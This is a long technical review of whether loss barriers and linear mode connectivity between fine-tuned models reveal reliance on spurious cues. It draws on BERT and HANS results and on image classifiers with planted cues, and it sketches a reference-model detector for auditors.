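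They also tested an extreme version of this idea, in which there are no separate basins and all the models sit around the foot of one round hill in the loss surface. A line between two models would cross only the edge of the hill if they were neighbors, but would cross the summit if they were on opposite sides. The convexity gap would then depend on distance alone, so pairs within a cluster and pairs from different clusters should show the same relation between distance and gap. The fitted lines for the two kinds of pair had different slopes, which counts against the single hill, although there was no stark division between them.

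Even if distance works for these models, it may not work for others. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to some point, copied it, slightly perturbed the copy's weights, and trained both on the same data in the same order. They then measured how far apart the two ended up. Their networks included image classifiers and two language models, BERT and OLMo. Distance and loss barrier were strongly correlated in some settings but not in general. An auditor who wanted to use distances instead of barriers would first have to check that the two agree for the type of model being audited.

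Sharpness, with its correlation of only 0.24, is a weaker rival. Juneja and colleagues defined it as

sharpness = 100 · ( max L(θ + y) − L(θ) ) / ( 1 + L(θ) )

where each weight θᵢ may change by at most 0.00001·(|θᵢ| + 1), and gradient steps search for the change y that raises the loss most. They report only one size of neighborhood, so a wider one might give a different answer.

The strength of the basin signal depends on the measure used. The ordinary loss barrier has a correlation of −0.49 with overlap accuracy, so it accounts for about 24 percent of the variation, roughly half as much as the convexity gap. With 100 models, the 95 percent confidence interval around the convexity gap's correlation of 0.67 runs from about 0.55 to 0.77. Chance could easily explain the drop to 0.65 with half the sample, but it less easily explains the ordinary barrier's weaker correlation.

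Juneja and colleagues introduced the convexity gap and tested it in the same study, on the same models, so its advantage over the ordinary barrier is less certain. The similar correlation for QQP gives it some support. But much of the other research on linear connectivity uses the ordinary barrier, and those results may not carry over to the convexity gap.

The position of the ridge is also a poor guide to where behavior changes. On the straight line between a low scorer and a high scorer, the loss on ordinary data peaks, but the loss on the overlap pairs has no matching peak. Juneja and colleagues also connected two such models by a bent path along which the ordinary loss stays nearly constant but the loss on the overlap pairs peaks. Models that rely heavily on word overlap therefore lie along a low-loss route between the two basins, and the ordinary loss does not distinguish them from other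 models on that route.

### Where the clusters fade

A basin that predicts a model's use of one heuristic may not predict its use of another. For example, an auditor could correctly place a candidate model in the larger MNLI cluster and still learn almost nothing about its use of the subsequence heuristic.

A more serious limit is that the RoBERTa models did not form clear clusters. They did much better on the overlap pairs than the BERT models, yet the barriers among them were about as large as those among the BERT models. A barrier between two RoBERTa models is therefore weak evidence that they follow different heuristics, even though they share an origin.

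Juneja and colleagues suggest that clear clusters may be a sign that a model would benefit from more pretraining. If so, the signal could fade as pretraining gets longer. The fine-tuned models might still end up in different basins. Kwok and colleagues found that although pretrained networks are far more stable than randomly initialized ones, more pretraining made some language models less stable. Longer pretraining could therefore leave the barriers in place but remove their connection to a heuristic, as seems to have happened with RoBERTa.

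The clusters also depend on how fine-tuning begins. Usually the head, the small classifier on top of BERT, starts with random weights and trains together with the rest of the network. Head-first training updates only the head in the first stage and the whole network in the second. The first stage is a convex problem, which has no separate valleys, so different runs should begin the second stage from similar points. When Juneja and colleagues trained MNLI models this way, the convexity gaps shrank dramatically and the clusters were no longer evident, though a slight outlier remained.

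When the basins merged, the distribution of scores on the overlap pairs shifted only slightly. The shift would probably have been larger if basins caused most of the variation in these scores. A routine change to the training procedure could therefore remove most of the signal an auditor relies on without making the models behave alike.

CoLA has the opposite difficulty, because its second basin is so rare. If the true rate is 1 in 48, ten randomly chosen reference models would all come from the main basin 81 percent of the time. A detector that treated isolated models as suspect would also have rejected the best of the 48 models. The CoLA runs all began with the same head and differed only in the order of the training data, so a shared head is not enough to keep every run in the same basin.

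### Later evidence from seeds and larger models

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, which would fine-tune a new set of models, cluster them by their convexity gaps and compare the clusters with scores on a diagnostic set, for BERT or a newer language model. Later studies address parts of the claim, including its starting point that runs which differ only by chance can behave differently. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports significant variation between fine-tuning seeds on GLUE, the collection that includes MNLI, QQP and CoLA, both in overall scores and in the predictions for individual examples.

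But fine-tuning may not be the main source of such differences. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. The training text gave geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. Each city appeared only as a code, so a model had to infer where the cities were from how they related to one another.

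Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups. The models' final pretraining losses were within 5 percent of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Median accuracy on unmixed examples was 89 percent, and it was often high even for models that failed the mixed ones.

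To separate the two sources of chance, they took 43 of the pretrained models at random and fine-tuned each with ten different seeds. The standard deviation was 0.036 between pretraining seeds and 0.021 between fine-tuning seeds of the same pretrained model. The share of the variance due to pretraining is then

0.036² / (0.036² + 0.021²) ≈ 0.75

or 73.6 percent from the unrounded figures. A smaller experiment gave 89.9 percent, but its seven pretrained models were chosen to cover the whole range from bad to good, which tends to raise the figure.

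This matters for basins because all 100 MNLI models started from the same pretrained BERT, so the gaps between them can reflect only differences that arose during fine-tuning. If pretraining has already fixed how a model generalizes, all the models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint may fail in the same way and share a basin, and comparing them would not reveal the failure. An auditor would need reference models from other pretraining runs, whose weights are much harder to compare.

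BERT's accuracy on the overlap pairs ranged from 5 to 55 percent across fine-tuning seeds alone. This seems to contradict the finding, but Yang and Park also found that the fine-tuning seed mattered a great deal for pretrained models on the boundary between failure and success. One of them ranged from 9 to 31 percent. BERT may be on a similar boundary for word overlap, and RoBERTa may be past it. That would explain why clusters appear in one and not the other, but nobody seems to have tested it.

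Yang and Park cite the work on basins but measure no barriers. They found that the more a model's weights changed during fine-tuning, the worse it tended to generalize, with a correlation of −0.40. This accounts for only 16 percent of the variation, too little to judge a single model by. But it suggests checking whether the smaller MNLI cluster in the BERT result consists of models that moved further, because models that move far from a common starting point will often be far from one another as well.

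Their experiments use mostly synthetic data, and they study a failure to combine two groups of cities, not reliance on a known spurious cue. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports related evidence from 11 language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Knowledge that a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations) could extract well before fine-tuning tended to generalize better afterwards. The correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.92, and the result held across fine-tuning seeds. At this scale too, much of what determines generalization seems to be in place before fine-tuning starts.

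Other studies compare pretraining runs by their outputs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size generally had similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models from the same collection. Late in training, the larger models became more alike, but the smallest did not.

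Even if larger models converge on the same behavior overall, they could still differ in their heuristics, so basins could still matter. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the models agreed least on infrequent words, where they ended up further apart than they had been before training. Inputs that contradict a spurious cue are also infrequent in the training data. Neither study measured the barriers between runs.

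Some recent studies measure linear connectivity in transformers. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) evaluates the connections between models by their loss, image accuracy and ability to predict ordinary text. These measures would not show which heuristic a model follows. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports that linearly connected models consistently generalize better. This gives some support to the view that connectivity reflects general quality, but that view cannot fully explain the BERT results, because the models that scored low on HANS were also well connected to one another.

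*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives another reason for caution about barriers. It attributes many failures of linear connectivity to correctable statistical artifacts rather than a basic incompatibility between the models. Some of the barriers between BERT or RoBERTa models could come from such artifacts. Juneja and colleagues tried reordering neurons but did not report other corrections.

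The word "basin" also appears in research on large language models, with a different meaning. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, add random noise to the weights of a single model and measure how much its benchmark score falls. A model has a basin of size σ if

S(θ) − E[ S(θ + ε) ] ≤ τ

where S is the score, ε is random noise with standard deviation σ in each weight, E is the average over the noise and τ is a small tolerance. They tested models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Larger models tolerated more noise. Inside the basin, scores barely changed, and outside it they collapsed.

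This is closer to sharpness than to linear connection between siblings, and sharpness was a poor guide to the heuristics of the BERT models. The sharp edges also appear only when each answer is scored as right or wrong. The surface was smooth under measures based on the probabilities a model assigns. The size of the basin also depends on the capability being tested, so a model can leave the basin for one benchmark while remaining in it for another. After ten steps of harmful fine-tuning, the safety score collapsed in the direction of the change while other scores held up.

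Chen and colleagues also use a theorem that, in principle, connects distance in weight space to behavior on any test. For a score between 0 and 1, averaged over the noise, the difference between two models is at most

‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ / ( √(2π) · σ )

The theorem would apply to accuracy on a diagnostic set even if nobody had one. A candidate close enough to a reference would have to behave similarly, at least after noise is added. But with σ = 0.003, the value in the paper's example for Qwen2.5-7B, the bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing once the two models are more than about 0.0075 apart. Random noise with this σ typically moves a model with seven billion weights by about 250, so the guarantee covers only models that are almost identical.

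## What does a barrier reveal about image classifiers trained with planted cues?

Lubana and colleagues planted artificial cues in training images and found no straight low-loss path between classifiers that relied on the cue and classifiers that ignored it. They also found that when fine-tuning created a barrier between a model and its earlier version, the model's use of the cue had changed. Both results support the idea that a barrier indicates different mechanisms. The reverse inference, that connected models rely on the same cues, has weaker support and fails in some simple cases.

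The BERT models in the previous sections differed only by chance, and researchers had to work out afterwards what separated them. Lubana and colleagues instead chose in advance what each model would rely on. Earlier studies of image classifiers had mostly compared networks trained on the same data. Such networks tend to learn the same simple features, which may be one reason those studies found such simple paths between them.

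### Mechanistic similarity

Lubana and colleagues treat each labeled image as the product of a list of independent attributes, such as shape and background:

(x, y) = G(z₁, z₂, ..., zₘ)

Here x is the image, y its label, each z an attribute, and G the process that turns attributes into a labeled image. An intervention Aᵢ sets the attribute zᵢ to some value α and leaves the other attributes and the label alone. A model with weights θ is invariant to Aᵢ if the intervention does not raise its average loss on the data set D:

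L(θ; D) = the average, over all α, of L(θ; D with zᵢ set to α)

If I(θ) is the set of interventions to which the model is invariant, two models are mechanistically similar when

I(θ₁) = I(θ₂)

One boat classifier might rely on the blue background and another on the boat's shape. If we replace each boat with a bird but keep the background and the label "boat", the first classifier's loss stays the same and the second's rises. If we change the background instead, the reverse happens. The two models are mechanistically dissimilar because they are invariant to different changes. A third classifier that needs both shape and background is invariant to neither change, so it is dissimilar to both of the other classifiers.

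Mechanistic similarity concerns only how models respond to changed inputs, so two networks could be mechanistically similar even if their internal computations differ. The definition is also all-or-nothing. A model that loses two points of accuracy when the cue changes and one that loses seventy both lack invariance to it, although an auditor would want to distinguish them.

Lubana and colleagues prove that testing the attributes one at a time is enough, because a model that is invariant to each of two changes is invariant to both together. The proof assumes that each change leaves the model's output the same on every input, including inputs already altered by another change. Average loss on ordinary data cannot guarantee this. For example, if three cues always agree with the label and a model follows the majority, changing any one cue causes no errors. The model looks invariant to all three,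 but it can fail when two change at once.

### The planted cues and the four tests

Real photographs rarely allow anyone to change one attribute and nothing else. Lubana and colleagues therefore added cues that they could control to three sets of images:

- **CIFAR-10** contains small photographs in ten classes. The cue is a box of 3 by 3 pixels whose position depends on the class.
- **CIFAR-100** has a hundred classes. The first digit of the class number determines the color of the box, and the second determines its position.
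- **Dominoes** joins each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing from the matching class of another dataset, Fashion-MNIST. Every airplane might come with a T-shirt, for example.

The researchers varied the share of training images that had the cue, up to 100 percent. They deliberately made the cues easy to learn. Neural networks have a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple features rather than complex ones. The position of a box is much simpler than the shape of an airplane, so a network trained on enough images with boxes relies mostly on the box.

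They then tested each model on four versions of the test images: with the cue, without it, with a randomized cue (for example, a box in a random position), and with the cue intact but the photograph replaced by one from another class. In the last version, the correct label is the one that matches the cue, so a model that uses only the photograph should score about 10 percent on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing.

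The third version matters most for detecting reliance, because a model that has learned to use both the box and the photograph can do well when they agree and when the box is absent. Its reliance on the box shows only when the two conflict.

### Curved paths without straight ones

Lubana and colleagues first trained two common types of image classifier, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, from scratch on images with the cue and on images without it. They then looked for low-loss paths between the resulting models. Besides straight lines, they tried quadratic curves:

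θ(t) = (1 − t)²·θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)·θ₁₂ + t²·θ₂, with t running from 0 to 1

The additional set of weights θ₁₂ bends the path into a curve. Unlike a straight line, this path must be trained by adjusting θ₁₂ until the points along the curve have low loss on a chosen data set.

Quadratic curves easily connected the two kinds of model, but straight lines did not, even after permutation alignment, which here meant reordering neurons to match the two networks' activations as closely as possible. A curve fitted to one version of the images did not keep the loss low on the other versions. Models at different points along the curve responded differently to a changed cue or photograph, so reliance on the cue shifted along the path while the loss on the fitted data stayed low.

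The missing straight paths are weaker evidence than they may seem. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* notes that separately trained networks often have a severe barrier halfway between them, and this can happen without any planted cue. Permutation alignment may also miss the best order of the neurons. A useful control would be two separately trained ResNet-18 models that both ignore the cue. If alignment connected those two but not the mixed pair, we could more confidently attribute the remaining barrier to the cue. Lubana and colleagues do not appear to report this control for their large networks, although they do for a much smaller one.

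### Fine-tuning on images without the cue

The fine-tuning experiments largely avoid this problem because they compare each model with an earlier version of itself. Lubana and colleagues trained a model on images with the cue, fine-tuned it for 100 passes over the original images without the cue, and interpolated between the weights before and after fine-tuning. They varied the initial learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

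After fine-tuning on clean images with a small or medium learning rate, the original and fine-tuned models usually remained linearly connected on images with the cue, and they responded similarly to all four tests. The fine-tuned model still relied on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two models, and the fine-tuned model ignored the cue.

The pattern for small learning rates had one exception. If every image in the first stage had the cue, a barrier appeared and the model's behavior changed. Lubana and colleagues explain that such a model had learned nothing useful about the photographs themselves, so it had to learn a new mechanism to classify images without the cue.

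This exception helps rule out the simpler explanation that a large learning rate produces the barrier and the change in behavior independently. Training settings may well affect barriers by themselves. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) compares barriers across optimizers, learning rates and batch sizes, using runs that start from the same random weights. But a barrier at a small learning rate must have another cause. Even so, a model learning a new task probably moves a long way in weight space, and that distance might explain the barrier. A more direct test would continue training at a large learning rate on images that still have the cue. If a barrier appeared while the model's use of the cue stayed the same, the barrier would not be a reliable sign of a changed mechanism.

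A second set of experiments gives exact scores for what fine-tuning leaves behind. Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images, 60 percent of which had the box, and then fine-tuned it at a medium learning rate on 2,500 clean images. The table compares its accuracy with what we would expect from two idealized models, where "a" stands for the second model's ordinary accuracy:

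| Test images | Follows only the box | Ignores the box | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box present | 100% | a | 98.4% |
| Box absent | 10% | a | 75.7% |
| Box in a random position | 10% | a | 23.6% |
| Photograph replaced, box kept | 100% | 10% | 83.4% |

After fine-tuning, the model correctly classifies 75.7 percent of images without the box. But when the box is present and conflicts with the photograph, the model usually predicts the class the box indicates. Testing only on clean images would miss this problem and might lead someone to conclude that fine-tuning had worked.

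Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at a medium learning rate changed the model more when the cue had been more common in the first stage. With the box in 90 percent of the original images, accuracy with a randomized box was 49.6 percent instead of 23.6. This fits the explanation that a model that has learned less about the photographs has to change more, but the same score did not rise on CIFAR-100 or Dominoes. Lubana and colleagues do not report barriers for these models, so the scores measure the models' behavior but do not test its link to connectivity.

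### Forcing a barrier

If a barrier goes with a change of mechanism, pushing a model across a barrier should change what it relies on. Lubana and colleagues tested this with connectivity-based fine-tuning, a method that starts from a cue-reliant model θ_C and minimizes the sum of three terms:

L_clean(θ) + E | 1 − L_cue(θ(t)) | + (1/K) · Σₖ ‖ rₖ(cue) − rₖ(clean) ‖²

The first term is the ordinary loss on the 2,500 clean images. In the second, θ(t) is a random point on the straight line between θ and θ_C, E is the average over such points, and L_cue is the loss on images with the cue. This term is smallest when the loss on the line is 1, so it encourages a barrier of limited height. For each of the K classes, the third term compares the network's average internal representation, rₖ, on images with and without the cue, and encourages the two to be similar.

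When the box was in 60 percent of the original images, the resulting CIFAR-10 model scored 71.5 percent on images with the box, 74.1 percent on images without it, and 73.4 percent on images with the box in a random position. When the researchers replaced the photograph but kept the box, the model scored 8.75 percent, about the same as guessing. By these measures, the model had almost stopped using the box.

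Removing the method's terms one at a time helps show what the barrier term contributes. On CIFAR-10, the method without its barrier term still scored 69.3 percent with a randomized box. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on forcing a barrier. The barrier term mattered more on CIFAR-100, where removing it lowered accuracy with a randomized cue from 36.4 to 17.5 percent. Removing it also raised the share of replaced photographs that the model assigned to the cue's class from 14.6 to 81.6 percent.

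Even with all three terms, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 65.0 percent with the cue to 42.7 percent without it. Lubana and colleagues therefore overstate this result when they describe the resulting models as completely invariant to the cue.

Without the invariance term, the method failed on Dominoes. With the cue in 90 percent of the original images, the model scored 66 percent when the clothing picture was absent but only 21.2 percent when it was present and matched the photograph. Lubana and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated. It differed from the original model, as the barrier would suggest, but it still depended on the cue. A barrier between a candidate and a cue-reliant reference model therefore does not show that the candidate ignores the cue.

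### Which way the implication runs

The central claim of Lubana and colleagues, that a barrier which survives any reordering of the neurons implies different mechanisms, is a conjecture. Its converse is a separate claim:

| Claim | Equivalent form | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The conjecture: a barrier implies different mechanisms | Similar models are connected | Experiments with planted cues |
| The converse: connected models share their mechanisms | Different mechanisms imply a barrier | A proof for a small network when the mechanisms differ in complexity; false in general |

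Lubana and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network, models with different mechanisms cannot be linearly connected. They present this theorem as a proof of the conjecture in that setting, but it supports a restricted version of the converse.

The network in the theorem has one hidden layer of N neurons and two classes to distinguish:

f(x) = (1/N) · Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

As before, σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each attribute has a complexity K. For K = 0, a single threshold separates the classes. For K = 4, the attribute's values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating the classes takes four boundaries.

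The core of the argument is that neurons cannot switch on or off along a straight path without a barrier:

1. Suppose two networks fit the training data perfectly and the loss stays at zero on the straight line between them. The output for each training input must then stay constant along the line.
2. As we move along the line, the contribution of each neuron is either straight or has an upward bend where the neuron switches on or off. All the neurons have the same positive outgoing weight, so these bends cannot cancel. The sum can be constant only if no neuron switches.
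3. After any reordering, matching neurons in the two networks must therefore be active for the same inputs. Lubana and colleagues argue that this is impossible if the models use attributes of different complexity, because their neurons are active at different rates.

The second step may fail for ordinary networks, where some outgoing weights are negative and the bends in different neurons can cancel. Proving the conjecture itself would also require showing that models with the same mechanism have matching neurons after some reordering.

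Lubana and colleagues trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on 50,000 artificial examples, using attributes with K = 0 and K = 4. A network trained with both attributes used only the simpler one, K = 0. Its loss did not change when they randomized the K = 4 attribute, but rose to about 20 times its original level when they randomized the K = 0 attribute. This network was linearly connected to one trained on the K = 0 attribute alone, and neither was connected to a network trained on the K = 4 attribute. Two networks trained separately on the K = 4 attribute were connected after permutation alignment. This control seems to be missing for ResNet-18, and its result agrees with both the conjecture and its converse.

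Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that two models can use different features without a barrier between them. The simplest example is a pair of linear models on data where two features, x₁ and x₂, both always equal the label. One model outputs x₁ and the other outputs x₂. The model halfway between them outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is also always correct. The loss is zero along the whole line between the two models, so it doesn't show that they would behave differently if x₂ stopped matching the label.

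Nonlinear networks might also be connected if they use different attributes of similar complexity. Lubana and colleagues consider this possible in theory but unlikely in practice. They argue that a network would normally learn all the predictive attributes of the same complexity during training, so two networks would not differ in which of them they use.

A more practical exception arises when only the last layer changes. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that a network can learn the real and spurious features in separate subnetworks, and that retraining the last layer reduces its reliance on the spurious one. This retraining is a convex problem, like the first stage of head-first training, so there cannot be a barrier between the original model and the retrained one, even though they rely on the cue to different extents. If both retain some reliance, they may count as mechanistically similar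 under the all-or-nothing definition, but the difference in reliance could matter a great deal to an auditor.

The conjecture is also hard to refute unless someone first specifies which attributes count. Barriers appeared between RoBERTa models too, but did not separate them by their use of word overlap. A defender could reply that those models must differ in some untested attribute. The conjecture makes a definite prediction for planted cues because the list of attributes is short, but an auditor working with natural data could accept the conjecture and still not know whether a barrier is related to the suspected cue.

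### Do basins correspond to algorithms?

Some critics in online discussions object that basins do not correspond to distinct algorithms. Their main example is a small network that learns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Such a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later gives correct answers to new ones. Yet the parts that carry out a general method of addition start to form early, while memorization still determines nearly all the answers. The network develops two algorithms at once, and its path down the loss surface does not reveal the second one.

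If a basin is any region connected by low-loss paths, the evidence from planted cues supports the critics. The quadratic curves join models that rely on the box to models that do not, so both are in the same region. Juneja and colleagues found a similar case for text, a bent path between a high-scoring and a low-scoring BERT model that took only about 720 training steps to fit.

Lubana and colleagues also prove that a low-loss path joins any two such models if the network is large enough. Critics have questioned how far this proof applies to ordinary networks. On one reading, a theorem it relies on requires a layer with about two neurons per training example, or 100,000 for CIFAR-10. The curves found in the experiments do not depend on this proof.

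The proposal to detect cues from weights uses the narrower definition of a basin, which requires straight paths. The modular addition example is a weaker objection to this version because it does not involve barriers between finished models. But it shows that a model can contain a mechanism with little effect on its current answers. *Complexity Matters* likewise finds that networks learn real and spurious features at the same time, to a degree that depends on each feature's complexity and on how strongly the spurious one correlates with the label. A model's location may then reflect a mixture of mechanisms, which is hard to describe with a single phrase such as "relies on the cue".

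Even models joined by straight paths can differ considerably. Yunis examined groups of linearly connected networks that did not fit their training data perfectly. The share of examples that every model in a group classified correctly was well below the models' average accuracy, and Yunis concludes that these models are not similar functions. Some gap is inevitable, because an example counts only if every model gets it right. Models from different groups agreed even less, so group membership was still somewhat informative about agreement. The comparison also doesn't show whether the models rely on different cues, because models that rely on the same cue can make different mistakes on individual training examples.

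### From planted cues to natural ones

Lubana and colleagues left natural images to future work and suggested using generative models to produce the altered versions of them. Juneja and colleagues proposed looking for basins of image classifiers that avoid particular spurious correlations. Tests of either idea on natural cues since 2023 are hard to find, and recent work on such cues mostly addresses other questions.

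Part of the argument seems to carry over to natural cues. The planted cues were much simpler than the photographs, and natural cues may often be simpler than the features that should determine the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually indicates whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The network learned the background much faster than the bird. If this is because the background is simpler, the theory would predict a barrier between a model that relies on the background and one that relies on the bird, but the experiment did not test this prediction.

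Waterbirds would be a good dataset to start with, because its makers pasted birds onto photographs of other places. Researchers could change the bird or the background separately and repeat all four tests. This is harder with CelebA, a collection of face photographs in which blond hair correlates with smiling. Researchers would have to edit the hair without altering the rest of the face, or settle for comparing groups of different people.

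*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) studies when networks stop relying on shortcuts, using Waterbirds, CelebA and images with planted colored borders four pixels wide. In his 2026 thesis, Yunis used images that join a handwritten digit to a CIFAR photograph. The network at first relied entirely on the digit, and came to use the photograph only after several rounds of training with a method that draws on the singular vectors of its weight matrices. These experiments give further evidence that networks tend to rely on simple cues, but they do not show that barriers reveal this tendency.

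Natural images are likely to be harder for a detector than images with planted boxes. A box is the only cue of its kind, and the researchers could train one model with it and another without. A photograph of a boat may contain waves, a horizon, a harbor and a particular color of light, all of which help predict the label. Two models could rely on different combinations of these cues, some of them similar in complexity. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that different mechanisms might have no barrier between them in this situation.

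## How would a detector built on reference models work?

A detector would interpolate between the candidate and reference models, some that rely on the cue and some that do not. It would then assign the candidate to the group it connects to better, or abstain. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but nobody appears to have combined them and measured how often the detector misclassifies new models.

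### The procedure

1. Collect reference models of both kinds with the candidate's architecture. Juneja and colleagues had such a collection for BERT, and Lubana and colleagues trained their own image classifiers with and without a planted cue.
2. If the candidate and the references do not share an origin, apply permutation alignment. Lubana and colleagues did this for pairs of image classifiers.
3. Interpolate from the candidate to each reference, run the averaged networks on in-distribution or training data, and compute the convexity gap. Juneja and colleagues did this for every pair in their collection.
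4. Compute the gaps between the references too. Pairs of the same kind show how large a gap can be when two models share a heuristic, and this sets the threshold.
5. Assign the candidate to a kind if its gaps to that kind are small and its gaps to the other kind are large. Otherwise, abstain.

Steps 1 to 3 follow published experiments, while steps 4 and 5 are extrapolation. The clustering that Juneja and colleagues used assigns every model to a cluster, with no option to abstain. It also places all the models at once, because each model's position depends on its gaps to the others. A detector, however, has to place a model that arrives later. An auditor could either add the candidate to the table of gaps and repeat the clustering, which would slightly move the other models, or compare the candidate's gaps directly, as in the example below.

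The detector should measure the gaps on in-distribution data, where both kinds of model do well. For a planted cue, this means images that still have the cue. On images without it, a cue-reliant model already has a high loss, so the loss along the line between the two models would mostly reflect that failure.

Alignment can also require data. Lubana and colleagues matched neurons by their activations on the original, cue-free images, which an auditor may not have. They also tried images with the cue in a few experiments and noticed no difference.

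A threshold's reliability depends on how closely the reference models match the candidate. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. At the standard width and at twice that width, large barriers remained between the models even after alignment. Nothing in the training was designed to give the two models different cues, so a detector using a threshold from much wider networks could find a difference in heuristics that does not exist. Calibrating on same-kind pairs of the candidate's width would reveal this problem before the audit, because those pairs would also have large barriers.

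Kiss and colleagues also found that, in networks 16 times the standard width, accuracy rises by about 0.18 percentage points near both ends of the line between aligned models. If the loss dips in the same places, the convexity gap will exceed the ordinary barrier even when the models share a heuristic. The threshold and the test must therefore use the same measure, and preferably the same number of examples and interpolation steps.

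The number of references limits how strict the calibration can be. Suppose the candidate comes from the same training process as five references that share its heuristic. For each of these six models, we compute the median gap to the other five. Each model is equally likely to have the largest median, so a detector that abstains whenever this is the candidate will wrongly abstain one time in six. With n references of that kind, the rate is

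1 / (n + 1)

so a rate of 5 percent takes 19 references. This calculation also assumes that the references are a random sample of their kind. If an auditor picks the most extreme models, as Juneja and colleagues did for their first comparison, the two kinds will look better separated than they are for typical candidates.

### Labeling the references

Building the detector requires knowing what each reference model relies on. One way to find out is to test the model on a diagnostic set. Juneja and colleagues scored their MNLI models on all the HANS test pairs where a given heuristic fails. The models choose among three answers (entailment, neutral and contradiction) but HANS has only two, so they used the higher of the neutral and contradiction scores as the non-entailment score.

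The result is a percentage, so a detector with two kinds of reference model needs a cutoff to separate them. The BERT models' overlap scores vary widely, with no obvious point at which reliance on word overlap begins. The auditor therefore has to choose the cutoff, and the meaning of the verdict depends on that choice.

The other way to label the reference models is to control the cue during training, as Lubana and colleagues did. But training history isn't a reliable label by itself. Some of their models still relied on the box after fine-tuning on clean images, so it would have been wrong to label them "cue-free" based on their recent training. Lubana and colleagues found this by testing the models on altered images.

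For a natural cue, both ways of building the references usually require out-of-distribution data. To train a boat classifier that ignores water, a developer needs pictures of boats on land or some way to edit the water out. The method therefore still requires out-of-distribution knowledge, but to build the references rather than to test the candidate.

An auditor can reuse existing labels, such as the public HANS scores of the 100 BERT models, to test any number of candidates. But the candidates must have the same architecture as the labeled models, and preferably be fine-tuned from the same BERT weights on the same task. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes public "model zoos", large collections of trained networks that researchers use to study weights. A zoo could supply more reference models, but each would need a label for its reliance on the cue.

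### A worked verdict

In an example with invented numbers, an auditor has five references that rely heavily on word overlap and five that rely on it less. The 20 same-kind pairs have gaps of at most 0.06, and the 25 mixed pairs have gaps of at least 0.12. The auditor assigns a candidate to a kind if its median gap is at most 0.06 to references of that kind and at least 0.12 to references of the other kind.

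| Candidate | Gaps to the high-reliance references | Median | Gaps to the low-reliance references | Median | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.27 | 0.21 | High reliance |
| B | 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.07, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.07 | Abstain: between the groups |
| C | 0.24, 0.26, 0.29, 0.31, 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.22, 0.25, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.27 | Abstain: far from both groups |

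Candidate A is the clear case because all its gaps to the high-reliance references are within the range for models that share a heuristic, and all its gaps to the low-reliance references are outside it. The classification is still relative to the references. If A had matched the low-reliance references instead, and those were like the larger cluster of BERT models, A would probably still get most of the overlap pairs wrong.

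Candidate B lies between the groups, as some of the BERT models did. It might rely on word overlap to an intermediate extent, or a developer might have made it by averaging the weights of two models. A larger data sample or more references might show which group B belongs to, or confirm that it belongs to neither, in which case the detector can't provide any more information about it.

Candidate C shows why a detector should be able to abstain. A detector that had to choose the nearer group would report low reliance, because 0.27 is less than 0.29. But the gaps within each group vary by about 0.11, so a difference of 0.02 means very little. C resembles neither kind of reference, so more references of the same two kinds are unlikely to help. An auditor should therefore report this separately from a case like B.

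### When no reference has the candidate's heuristic

Three explanations would produce the same gaps for candidate C. It may follow a heuristic that none of the references has. It may generalize better than all of them, like the isolated CoLA model that had the best out-of-distribution score. Or it may share a heuristic with one group but lie far from it because its developer used different training settings or because the alignment failed.

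A barrier between C and the cue-reliant references would not show that C ignores the cue. C might have learned to avoid the class that the cue indicates, as Dominoes models did when Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned them without the invariance term. This happened at every proportion of cue images they tried in the original training, from 60 to 90 percent.

A new heuristic that produces no barrier would be worse for the auditor, because the detector would not abstain. This could happen if the cues are similar in complexity, though Lubana and colleagues think it unlikely. For example, a classifier that recognizes boats by the horizon might have small gaps to references that recognize them by water, and the detector would then incorrectly report water as the cue with high confidence.

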